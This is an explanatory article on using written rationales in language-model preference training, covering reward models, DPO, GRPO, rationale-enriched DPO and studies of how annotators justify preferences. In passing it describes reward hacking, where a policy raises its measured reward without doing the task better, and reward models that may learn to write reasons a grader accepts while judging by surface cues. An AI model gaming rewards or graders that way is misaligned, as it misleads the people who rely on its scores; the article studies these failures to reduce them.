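# Rationales Attached to Preference Comparisons in Language Model Reward Training

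## What is a rationale in preference training, and where can it enter?

Preference training adjusts a language model that has already learned to predict text so that it gives answers people prefer. Developers usually use preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response is better. A rationale is text, written by a person or another language model, that gives reasons for that preference. Several research groups have added rationales to preference data since 2024, with mixed results.

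### One pair, with and without reasons

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of about 7,000 pairs built at NVIDIA. The instructions to annotators include a worked example. The prompt asks for a list of four actions that can increase the emission of oxygen, marked with lower-case letters from D onwards. Response 1 lists planting trees, growing algae, creating green spaces and keeping indoor plants, under the letters d to g. Response 2 uses capital letters and lists photosynthesis, respiration, exercise and forestation. It also states that respiration consumes oxygen and, in the next sentence, that faster respiration adds oxygen to the air. Response 1 is labeled much better, the strongest of three grades.

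Many rules would reproduce that label. A model could learn to prefer lower-case markers, true statements, shorter items, or answers that open with trees. The written justification in the example gives the reasons that counted: the markers in Response 2 are not lower case, its facts about respiration are wrong, and it does not read coherently.

Training on more pairs will eliminate some of the wrong rules, since a preference for trees doesn't help on a question about tax. But rules that correlate with the labels across a whole dataset survive, and the standard example is length. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) observe in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* that a judge may prefer a longer answer in one pair because it is complete and a shorter answer in another because it is concise. In UltraFeedback, one of the two datasets they use, preferred responses average 1,305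 characters and rejected ones 1,124. In the other, Orca, preferred responses are shorter, averaging 784 characters against 978 for rejected ones. A model can therefore reduce its training error by favouring longer responses on UltraFeedback and shorter ones on Orca, whatever the reasons behind the individual labels.

A rationale can also be wrong while the label is right. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One response offers sympathy and three pieces of advice in bullet points. The other explains the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. The reference rationale favours the first response for its empathy. A model also favours the first response, but because a bulleted list is easier to scan. The model's choice matches the label, but someone who learned from its rationale would reward bullet points.

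### From labels to a reward

Most methods turn labels into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a judge will choose A about 82 times in 100. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference between them, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. A single score therefore has no meaning as an absolute grade.

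The scores come from a scalar reward model. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues build theirs in the usual way, by adding one linear layer to a language model. This layer converts the model's internal representation of the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number. Training then minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the labelled pairs. With the scores above, the loss is 0.20 if the annotators chose A and 1.70 if they chose B. The gradient on the score gap is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.18 if they chose A and 0.82 if they chose B. The label therefore affects the direction and size of the correction, but doesn't show which features of the text deserve the credit. Lai and colleagues consider reducing a preference to a label in this way to be one source of length and style bias, the tendency of a reward model to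 favour long, formatted or confident responses regardless of content.

The fitted reward model then stands in for the human judge. In *Lecture 6* of a course on training language models, Lambert divides the classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into three steps: collect preference pairs, train a reward model on them, and optimise the policy against that model. The policy is the language model being trained. It writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Training aims to maximise the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have drifted from those of a frozen starting copy. The penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates human judgment. With enough optimisation, a policy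 can raise its measured reward without doing the task any better, which is known as reward hacking.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, does away with the separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the starting copy's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

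r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y a response, π the policy, π₀ the frozen copy and Z(x) the rescaling constant. The two responses in a pair share a prompt, so Z(x) cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. What remains, for a pair in which A is the preferred response, is the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)] ).

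The method compares each response's probability under the policy with its probability at the start, and the loss falls as this ratio rises for the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Before training, the policy and the frozen copy are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. If training moves the preferred response's log-ratio to 3 and the rejected one's to −2, with β at 0.1, the loss drops to 0.47. A larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point. Lambert points out that because the loss depends only on the margin between the log-ratios, even the preferred response can become less probable, provided that the rejected one's probability falls faster.

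DPO removes the separate reward model but still learns from preference pairs. Each pair still records only which response was preferred, and a policy trained on UltraFeedback can still lower its loss by learning to write longer responses.

### Reward models that write

Unlike a scalar reward model, a generative reward model can still produce text. Given a prompt and two responses, it writes a critique that ends with a verdict a simple program can extract. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) instructs its model to sort each prompt into one of two types. For conversation, the model drafts weighted criteria and compares the responses against them. For mathematics or code, it solves the problem itself before evaluating the two responses.

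Critiques are attractive because a reader can inspect them, whereas a score of 2.0 comes with no explanation. Chen and colleagues describe scalar models as effective but opaque. They also concede that the reasoning of generative models has often been too superficial to support reliable judgments. Writing a critique of several hundred tokens also takes longer than computing one number, and a training run may need a great many judgments.

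A common way to train such a model is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of judgments on the same pair, and each earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 or −1 if it does not. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes judgments with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable. If six of eight verdicts are right, each right one scores about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that using the group average saves memory because it replaces the separate value model that older algorithms train.

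This kind of training is outcome-only, meaning that the reward depends only on the verdict. The basic form of GRPO also applies the same adjustment to every token of a judgment. In the presentation example, a critique that praises the bullet points and one that praises the empathy both end in the right verdict, so the algorithm reinforces them equally.

### Four points of entry

A rationale can enter this process at four places, and what it can achieve depends heavily on which one.

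Requiring annotators to give a rationale may improve their labels, even if no model trains on the rationale, because someone who has to justify a choice may read both responses more carefully. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) endorse this view in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* and cite earlier annotation projects. It is plausible, but HelpSteer2-Preference cannot confirm it, because all its annotators had to give reasons and there was no comparison group. The justifications in such datasets are also evidence of what people say they value in a response.

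A rationale can be an extra target in the policy's own loss. Just and colleagues add a term to the DPO loss that rewards the policy for assigning high probability to a rationale, given the prompt and the pair. The trained policy need not write rationales when it answers users, so any benefit comes from changing what it learns from the pair during training. Language models, some no larger than the policy, write the rationales in this line of work, so the cost per pair is small compared with paying people to write them.

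A rationale can be a critique that a reward model writes before its verdict. A language model conditions each token on those before it, so the critique can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a model to imitate the human justifications in their dataset, after rearranging each one to put the statement of preference last. Chen and colleagues had stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3, write arguments for the known label, trained their own model to imitate those arguments, and then applied GRPO. Outcome-only training can also shape the model's critiques without any imitation step.

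Finally, a rationale can serve as a reference for scoring a critique. A second model checks whether the reward model's critique agrees with a trusted rationale for the same pair. Lai and colleagues use an all-or-nothing reward, in which a judgment earns 1 only if its verdict matches the label and its critique captures the core reasons in the reference. Wang, Liu and colleagues use a graded reward. They split the human rationale into separate points and score the critique on how many it recovers and how near the top of its list they appear, but a wrong verdict reduces the reward to 0. Under either rule, the bullet-point critique from the presentation example should earn little or nothing. Scoring critiques this way is one form of rationale supervision, which is any training that imitates or rewards the reasons as well as the verdict.

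Scoring a rationale against a reference is reliable only if the reference is right and the model comparing them can detect agreement when the wording differs. Lai and colleagues use Google's Gemini 3 Pro both to produce the references and to make the comparison. Gemini writes the reference rationale for pairs that have only a label, and merges the reviews into one for pairs that have several human reviews. A reward model's score therefore reflects, to some extent, its agreement with Gemini.

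### How researchers measure the results

The obvious way to test a reward model is to train a policy with it and see whether people like the outcome. That is slow and expensive, as Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, so most papers instead report accuracy on a fixed set of labelled responses. But when Frick and colleagues trained policies with several reward models and had people vote on them, higher scores on RewardBench, then the standard test, correlated with worse policies among the top reward models. Their own benchmark, PPE, includes 16,038 pairs labelled by the public on the voting site Chatbot Arena.

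Five other benchmarks recur in the work on rationales:

- HelpSteer3 is a set of preference pairs with written reasons from expert annotators, covering general conversation, code, science and several languages; researchers use it for training as well as testing.
- RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, tests whether a reward model picks out the best response on matters such as factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and precise instructions.
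- RM-Bench tests whether a reward model notices small errors of content when style points the other way; in its hard setting the correct response is plain and the wrong one is longer or more elaborately formatted.
- JudgeBench consists of pairs in which one response is objectively correct and the other is not, on difficult questions of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.
- Arena-Hard v2 tests policies and not reward models: a judge model compares a policy's answers to hard user requests, including creative writing, with those of a baseline model.

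Random guessing gets half of all pairs right, so an accuracy of 75% is less impressive than it looks. Accuracy also has an upper limit on questions of taste, because competent people disagree and no reward model can match every label. A score in the seventies on HelpSteer3 may therefore be closer to the attainable maximum than the same score on JudgeBench.

### The claims at issue

Advocates of rationales make three claims. One is data efficiency. Just and colleagues hold that a policy trained with rationales reaches a given quality with fewer preference pairs. The intuition is that a binary label carries at most one bit of information, while a paragraph of reasons can carry far more if it is about the preference and not padding. But using fewer pairs does not necessarily save money or computing time, because a person or a model has to write the reasons and the policy has to train on the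 additional text.

Another claim is that rationales reduce length and style bias. Shorter answers alone would not establish this, because a policy can learn to favor short answers from its training data just as it can learn to favor long ones. Rationales that repeatedly cite concision as a strength may replace one bias with the other. Better evidence would come from comparisons that hold length constant, or from tests like the hard setting of RM-Bench, where judging by style leads to the wrong verdict.

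The most ambitious claim is that training on reasons teaches better judgment. Lai and colleagues and Wang, Liu and colleagues both argue for it. The main alternative explanation is that the model learns to write reasons that a grader accepts, while its verdict still depends on surface cues. A closer match between critiques and reference rationales would fit either explanation, because training rewarded that match. Accuracy on pairs where surface cues mislead is more informative, and so is the quality of policies trained with the reward model.

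## What do people write when they are asked to justify a preference?

Annotators follow written instructions when they justify a preference, and those instructions shape what they write. NVIDIA has released two large collections of human justifications. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference (October 2024) could write more or less what they liked, while those for HelpSteer3-Preference (March 2025) had to write one or two sentences, beginning with set words.

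### HelpSteer2-Preference: a free-text box

The data company Scale AI gave each pair of responses to three to five annotators, who judged it independently. Each annotator first rated both responses on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then chose a slight, clear or strong preference for one of them and typed a justification. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues did not offer a tie option because they wanted annotators to look harder at small differences, but annotators could declare both responses invalid.

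The guidelines ranked the reasons for preferring a response, starting with how well it followed the prompt's instructions, then factual correctness, formatting and clarity. If two responses tied on everything else, annotators were to choose the shorter one. Annotators got very little guidance on writing the justification itself, beyond a rule that they call the responses "@Response 1" and "@Response 2".

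The NVIDIA team then filtered out pairs on which annotators disagreed. They scored each preference from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), kept the three scores closest to each other, and averaged them. They discarded any pair whose three scores spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of pairs. For example, if four annotators gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, which span four points. The team also excluded from training another 22% of pairs whose scores averaged about zero, such as −1, −1 and 1, which left 7,118 pairs.

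The filtering raised weighted Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.489 to 0.878. Removing scores that disagreed was bound to raise kappa, so the lower figure is a better guide to how closely annotators agree. Both figures measure agreement only on scores. Three people can prefer Response 1 for three different reasons, and the published analyses do not measure how often that happened.

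Most justifications state the preference before the reasons. In 57.6% of them, the statement that one response is better appears only in the first sentence, and in another 27.5% it appears in both the first and the last. Only 7.3% state it only in the last sentence. The remaining 7.6% never state a preference. Some of these list strengths and weaknesses without comparing the responses, and some call the two equal although the form did not allow it. The team dropped this 7.6% because they feared a language model asked to repair the texts would invent things. This left 24,698 justifications, or 2.7 per pair.

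Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a model to write the full justification and then the verdict. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while the same base model trained to output only the label scored 90.0. Training on justifications helped slightly on the benchmark's difficult chat questions (82.2 against 80.0), which most resemble the training data, but hurt on mathematics and code (84.9 against 90.9). The team's best reward model, which scored 94.1, was trained on scores alone. They suspect that models learn why one response is better more effectively on their own than from human explanations. But they warn that the dataset is small and its text free-form, and that giving annotators more structured guidance might change the conclusion.

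### HelpSteer3-Preference: one or two sentences

The next dataset had more structure and was over four times as large. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 pairs judged by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI supplied annotators for general, scientific and coding prompts, and the translation company Translated supplied them for prompts in 13 languages other than English. Scientific prompts went to people with a relevant degree, and coding prompts to people who had worked as software engineers. Three to five people again judged each pair, and they could use a search engine but not a language model.

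The filtering followed the earlier procedure, except for a stricter rule that a single vote of "neither response is valid" removed the pair. Pairs that averaged zero stayed in the public release, but the team did not train reward models on them. Kappa after filtering was 0.890.

This time the rules for the justification were detailed. It had to be 10 to 50 words long and open with a sentence such as "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2". The guidelines ruled out lists, links and vague statements. They also ruled out the first person, so an annotator who found one story funnier had to present that as a fact about the story. Annotators also wrote a separate explanation of 50 to 250 words for each response's helpfulness score, in which they could not mention the other response. Much of what they thought about a pair may therefore be in those explanations and not in the justification.

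The NVIDIA team did not use the justifications to train the reward models in this paper. The scalar models learned from preference scores. The generative models wrote critiques, but they were rewarded for predicting scores close to the human ones and heavily penalized for breaking the required format, regardless of whether their critiques resembled the human justifications. The paper therefore does not show whether tighter instructions produce text that is more useful for training, although other groups have since trained on these justifications.

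### What the justifications are about

HelpSteer2 justifications average four sentences and 483 characters. The sentence stating the preference mentions both responses in 83% of cases, and the full justification does in 98%, so annotators nearly always compared the two. About half of the preference statements contain the word "because". HelpSteer3 justifications are shorter, at 215 characters on average, with averages ranging from 144 in the multilingual part to 247 for code.

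To find out what the texts discuss, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues took the 500 most frequent words in the HelpSteer2 justifications and picked out those related to each of the five rating scales. "Accurate", "wrong" and "missing" count towards correctness, for example, and "concise" and "detailed" towards verbosity. They also had a language model, Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, read each justification and answer yes or no to questions such as whether it discusses the correctness or completeness of the responses. Wang, Zeng and colleagues later applied the same word lists to both datasets. The results, as percentages of justifications, are hard to reconcile:

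| Topic | HelpSteer2, first word count | HelpSteer2, language model | HelpSteer2, later word count | HelpSteer3, word count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0 | 77.5 | 39.2 | 16.5 |
| Correctness | 12.9 | 61.4 | 67.7 | 49.4 |
| Coherence | 3.5 | 30.3 | 66.5 | 49.5 |
| Complexity | 0.6 | 8.0 | 17.1 | 9.2 |
| Verbosity | 4.0 | 23.6 | 46.5 | 31.2 |

The shares in the first count add up to 32%, so by that method at least two thirds of justifications mention none of the five topics. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues attribute this to the short word lists. A word count can also miss different forms of the listed words. In one sample justification from their own guidelines, the writer prefers a response for its "style and formatting" and its additional "facts", after noting that both responses answer "correctly". The lists contain "format", "fact" and "correct" but none of the forms used here,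 so a search for whole words finds nothing. A language model would recognise all three, but it may also count too many justifications, because almost any assessment of a response could pass as a discussion of its "helpfulness or understanding".

Short lists cannot be the whole explanation, because the later count used the same lists on the same dataset and found correctness in 67.7% of justifications, five times the earlier figure and more than the language model found. For coherence, complexity and verbosity, the later count is about double the model's. Neither paper explains the change. The two teams may have matched words differently, since a search for the letters "correct" also catches "correctly" and "incorrect". Word lists can also overcount, because "list" counts towards coherence even if the annotator is only repeating that the prompt asked for one. The claim that the five topics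 explain less than a third of the justifications is therefore unreliable. The ranking is a little more reliable, since correctness comes up often and complexity rarely, whichever method is used.

Comparisons between the datasets need similar care, because a longer text has more chances to contain a listed word. In HelpSteer3, verbosity words appear in 38.0% of coding justifications, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues attribute to a guideline that asked annotators to check whether code had enough comments. The share across the whole dataset is 31.2%, even though the guidelines said that length should usually have no direct effect on the preference. Some of these mentions may be about completeness rather than length, since the list includes "detailed" and "thorough". The published totals also combine words for short and long answers, so it is unclear whether annotators were praising short answers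 or long ones.

Stated reasons may also leave out whatever annotators are not supposed to care about. Nemotron detected stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness in only 5.9% of HelpSteer2 justifications, and agreement with the user's views or style in 1.4%. Earlier research had found that such qualities sway human judgments. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that their guidance kept annotators focused on substance, but it may equally have taught annotators which reasons to give. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a 1977 experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position, and they explained their choices by differences that did not exist. HelpSteer2 annotators also preferred the second response slightly more often than the first (41.6% against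 36.5%). Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, but if the order influenced annotators, their justifications are unlikely to show it.

### Other collections

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues describe HelpSteer2-Preference as the first open, general-purpose preference dataset with justifications written by people. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, from 2022, has over 160,000 labelled pairs. OpenAI's earlier comparisons of summaries and of long WebGPT answers each covered a single task. UltraFeedback includes short rationales written by GPT-4. PRISM recruited a demographically balanced group, steered conversations towards values, and recorded numerical scores for responses.

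The largest newer collection is Meta's Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) present in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It contains 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 44% of the annotations include a written explanation. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, so researchers can compare the reasons that different people give for the same choice.

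Their work also shows that annotators can only explain differences they are shown. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who tells a model they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that affirms the user's faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, no justification will mention religion, however much it matters to the annotator. Such gaps are common. When the team randomly sampled four responses from a model, as is usual, 60–80% of the sets contained no response expressing traditional values, or none stressing economic and physical security. Asking the model to write four responses that "represent diverse values" raised the average share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%.

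### Does asking for a reason improve the label?

The HelpSteer datasets have no comparison group, so they cannot be used to answer this. Community Alignment contains annotations with and without explanations, but comparing them would be informative only if the annotators who had to explain were chosen at random.

The best support for asking for rationales comes from a different task, judging how relevant web pages are to a search topic. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues collected over 10,000 such judgments from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and found that asking for a rationale made the judgments more reliable. A closely related paper, *The many benefits of annotator rationales for relevance judgments*, reports that experienced workers took no longer when they had to supply one. But both papers concern a specific form of rationale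 for judging one page at a time, and it is more work to compare two long answers and write a paragraph about them.

In contrast, *ER-Test* (2022), a study of methods that train language models on human explanations, found slightly lower agreement when annotators explained their labels. Fleiss' kappa, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.74 for annotators who gave only labels and 0.70 for those who also gave explanations. The gap is small, and agreement is not the same as accuracy, but there is no sign of a benefit. Agreement on the explanations themselves was 0.78 when annotators gave only explanations and 0.66 when they also had to choose the label. These explanations were also unlike HelpSteer justifications, since the researchers scored them by their overlap, which suits highlighted words better than prose.

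The same study is one of the few with pay rates available. Annotators were paid $0.25 per item for a label and $0.35 for a label with an explanation, or 40% more. The researchers set these rates from rough advance estimates of the time needed, so the rates do not measure the actual cost. NVIDIA gives no rate for either dataset; Scale AI's pay varied with the project, the skills required and the local cost of living. At 40 words a minute, typing the 24,698 HelpSteer2 justifications would take about 1,000 hours, not counting time spent reading or thinking. Less writing time is presumably one attraction of the shorter format in HelpSteer3.

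### Reasons for choices that people did not make

A fluent justification does not prove that its author holds the preference. Wu recruited 50 people online to compare pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. Each person judged 20 pairs and explained ten of their choices on a separate page that showed only one response, usually the one they had selected. In four of the ten cases, the page secretly showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had chosen it.

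Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. When asked why Lucifer is called the morning star, one participant picked an answer about the planet Venus. The swapped answer called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Justifications for unnoticed swaps matched genuine ones in length and writing time, so checking either would not catch them. Some described the response the participant had originally chosen, which suggests that part of the original judgment remained.

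The experiment made swaps unusually hard to spot because participants could not see the two responses side by side when they wrote, whereas HelpSteer annotators refer to both by number. Wu also counted a swap as noticed only if the participant explicitly said so, and some may have had doubts they didn't mention. The result shows that people can readily write reasons for a choice they did not make, but not that most ordinary justifications are invented.

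Preferences can be unstable even when no one tricks the annotator. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often give answers without holding any real preference. They compared the ratings one person gave to two very similar items. The ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 19.9% of cases in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. One PRISM annotator gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user says "Hello" and the model offers to help. When they removed the less consistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority view on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

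These are ratings of single items, and a choice between two responses may well be more consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable when one response is clearly better. But the HelpSteer filters only partly protect against inconsistent choices, because they compare annotators with each other and do not check whether the same person would choose the same way twice.

Written reasons could help explain even some unstable judgments. Another PRISM annotator gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer can look balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader has in mind. A sentence written with each score could show how the annotator read the answer that time. The scores for the "Hello" exchange probably have no such explanation, and a justification would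 only supply reasons for a number picked more or less at random.

Unreliable labels also increase length bias. In reward models that Wu trained on HH-RLHF, the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 to 0.29 when Wu swapped 30% of the labels at random. Swapping the labels of the closest pairs damaged the reward models far more than swapping those of clear-cut pairs, and people's choices are most likely to be arbitrary on close pairs. Wu recommends that annotators commit to explicit criteria before they choose, whereas annotators in HelpSteer3 justify their preference after ranking the responses.

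## How can preference optimization learn from a rationale?

A policy can learn from rationales by being trained to write them. Just and colleagues add this training to DPO and call the result rationale-enriched DPO, or RDPO. A language model writes the rationales after the choice has been made, just as HelpSteer3's annotators write theirs after choosing.

### Writing reasons for a known label

Just and colleagues show an off-the-shelf model the prompt and both responses, tell it which response won, and ask why. In most of their experiments, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 generated the rationales and was also the policy they then trained. They used two versions of the request, one for a general reason without details and the other for as much detail as possible. For example, one prompt in the Orca dataset asks for the facts in a sentence about the football club Ajax, in a fixed format. The general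 rationale is that the winning response gives only what the format requires, while the other adds an explanation. The detailed rationale works through the subjects, predicates and objects in the sentence.

The writer knows the label, so its rationale will nearly always support the right response, but the reasons may still be false. Another Orca question is about the organs that secrete hormones to keep the body in balance. In the general rationale, the winning response is better because it simply identifies the kidneys, while the other has "excessive detail". In the detailed rationale, the winner is better because it explains the hormones, while the other doesn't name any. At least one of these rationales misdescribes the losing response, but RDPO trains the policy to write whichever one is in the dataset.

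### From the chain rule to a loss

Suppose a judge sees a prompt x and responses A and B, prefers A, and gives the reason r. The chain rule of probability splits this event into two factors:

P(A ≻ B, r | x) = P(A ≻ B | x) · P(r | x, A ≻ B),

where A ≻ B means that the judge prefers A. DPO already provides an expression for the first factor. For the second, Just and colleagues use the policy as an ordinary language model, which reads the prompt, the two responses and the label and predicts the rationale one token at a time. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

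loss = DPO loss − γ log π(r | x, A ≻ B).

The number γ sets the weight of the rationale. The derivation from the joint probability implies γ = 1, so any other value is a practical choice.

The preference term trains the policy to make the rejected response less probable, measured against the policy's frozen copy. The rationale term uses no frozen copy and no rejected rationale, so it only trains the policy to imitate the given rationale. It also doesn't directly make response A more probable, because A is part of the text the policy reads before writing the rationale.

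Since the policy writes no rationales for users, the rationale term can help only through the weights that the two tasks share. Learning to explain that response B was wordy might strengthen features that also help the policy write concisely. The policy might equally pick up the rationales' short, direct style. RDPO policies did write much shorter answers than DPO policies. The derivation shows how to add a rationale to the loss, but not that doing so improves the policy's answers.

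The chain rule also allows the rationale to come before the choice, as in a generative reward model. RDPO puts the rationale after the choice, which leaves the DPO term unchanged and suits rationales whose writer already knew the label.

### How heavily does the rationale count?

The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so its magnitude grows with length. In the earlier example, β is 0.1 and the log-ratios are 3 for the preferred response and −2 for the rejected one, so the preference term is −log σ(0.5), or 0.47. If the policy gives each token of a 40-token rationale a probability of one half, each token adds 0.69 to the negative log-probability, for a total of 27.7. With γ at 1, the rationale term is almost 60 times the preference term, and the two would be equal only with γ at about 0.017. Averaging over the tokens instead of summing would reduce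 the rationale's contribution to 0.69.

Training, however, depends on the gradient of the loss, not its size. In this example, each response token's log-probability has a weight of β × (1 − 0.62), or about 0.038, in the gradient, positive for one response and negative for the other. Each rationale token has a weight of γ if the implementation sums over tokens and γ/40 if it averages.

Just and colleagues report a γ of 2.0 for their main RDPO experiments, but the sample command they published with their code sets it to 0.001. Neither the instructions for the code nor the experimental details in the paper specify whether the log-probability is summed or averaged. The formula taken literally is a sum. The consequences for the example are:

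| γ | Treatment of tokens | Rationale term | Weight per rationale token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Summed | 55.5 | 2.0 |
| 2.0 | Averaged | 1.39 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | Summed | 0.028 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | Averaged | 0.0007 | 0.000025 |

A γ of 2.0 seems sensible with averaging, because it gives rationale tokens about the same weight as response tokens. A γ of 0.001 makes more sense with a sum, so the paper and the sample command may follow different conventions. Combining the paper's 2.0 with a sum would make each rationale token count about 50 times as much as a response token. Responses usually contain more tokens than rationales, but probably not 50 times as many, so training would still be mainly on rationales.

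The experiments give indirect evidence about which convention Just and colleagues used, but they don't settle the question. Win rates changed little as γ rose from 1 to 10, which could mean that the rationale term already dominated at 1. The term was not negligible, because a policy trained on shuffled rationales, none of which matched its pair, lost nearly every comparison with the ordinary RDPO policy.

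Other methods with a similar loss keep the extra term small. *RbtAct* (2026) trains a policy to write peer-review comments, preferring comments that led authors to revise their papers over comments that the authors rebutted or deflected. The loss adds λ times the negative log-probability of the preferred comment to the DPO term, with a small λ. DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response. Unlike RDPO's rationale term, this extra term counteracts that fall by training the policy to imitate the preferred response.

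### Extension to ORPO

The same addition works with other preference losses. Just and colleagues also apply it to odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) and call the result RORPO. ORPO, as Fireworks AI explains in its documentation, combines imitation of the preferred response with a margin between the two responses, and needs no frozen copy of the policy. In symbols, the RORPO loss is

loss = −log P(A) − λ log σ( log[odds(A) / odds(B)] ) − γ log π(r | x, A ≻ B),

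where P is the average probability per token (a geometric mean) and odds(y) = P(y) / (1 − P(y)). Suppose P is 0.6 for the preferred response and 0.4 for the rejected one. The odds are 1.5 and 0.67, their ratio is 2.25, and the margin term before weighting is 0.37. The imitation term is 0.51.

Before RDPO training, Just and colleagues fine-tune the model on the preferred responses for one pass through the data. They skip this step for RORPO because the ORPO loss already includes imitation. They set γ to 10 for RORPO, which makes the rationale term for the earlier 40-token rationale 6.9 if averaged and 277 if summed. Either way, it outweighs the rest of the loss, so RORPO mostly trains the model to write rationales. RORPO still beat plain ORPO in their comparison.

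### Does information theory explain the benefit?

Just and colleagues support their method with two mathematical arguments. One asks how much a rationale reveals about the label. They reduce the rationale to a binary variable R, which records only which response it supports. Let Z be the label, S the prompt with its two responses, q the probability that the first response is preferred given S, and a the probability that the rationale supports the response that was actually preferred. Their formula then simplifies to

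I(Z; R | S) = H(qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)) − H(a).

The left side is the information the rationale gives about the label to someone who has already read the pair. H(p) is the entropy, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability p. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a coin that always lands the same way.

If a is 0.5, the rationale supports either response at random and provides no information. If a is 1, it provides H(q), all the missing information. Between these values, the information increases with a. For example, when q is 0.7, a rationale that is right 90% of the time provides 0.46 of a possible 0.88 bits. When q is 0.99, even a perfect rationale provides only 0.08 bits, because the pair already makes the label almost certain.

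Just and colleagues conclude that rationales help most when a model judging from the pair alone is biased or overconfident. The formula shows only that rationales can reveal more when the pair leaves the label in doubt, because it contains the true probability q but not any model's estimate of it. In RDPO, the rationale's writer knows the label, so a is close to 1 and the rationale counts as maximally informative, even though the training data already includes the label. The sentence "Response 1 is better" would count as maximally informative too. Anything a real rationale adds beyond the label is in its content, which this argument doesn't account for.

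The other argument concerns generalization error, the gap between a model's loss on its training pairs and its expected loss on new ones. A known theorem limits this gap by the amount of information that the trained weights contain about the training data. A model that memorizes less has less room to do worse on new pairs. Just and colleagues assume two conditions:

- The rationale and the label almost determine each other: H(R|Z) ≤ η₁ and H(Z|R) ≤ η₂, with both limits small.
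- Beyond the labels and rationales, the trained weights θ contain little information about the prompts and responses: I(θ; S | Z, R) ≤ δ, with δ small.

They then derive an upper bound on the gap for training with rationales, and another for training without them, where θ′ stands for the weights:

with rationales: gap ≤ √( (2s²/n) · [I(θ; Z) + δ + η₁] )

without rationales: gap ≤ √( (2s²/n) · [I(θ′; Z) + I(θ′; S | Z)] ).

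Here n is the number of pairs and s is a constant that limits how widely the loss varies. For example, suppose both models store 1,000 units of information about the labels. The model without rationales stores another 3,000 about the prompts and responses, while for the model with rationales, δ and η₁ add only 500. The totals are 4,000 and 1,500, so the model with rationales reaches the same bound with 37.5% as many pairs. Informally, a model trained on the reason a response won has less need to memorize incidental features, such as which answer mentioned trees first.

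But these are both upper bounds, so the true gap could be the same for both models, or smaller for the one without rationales.

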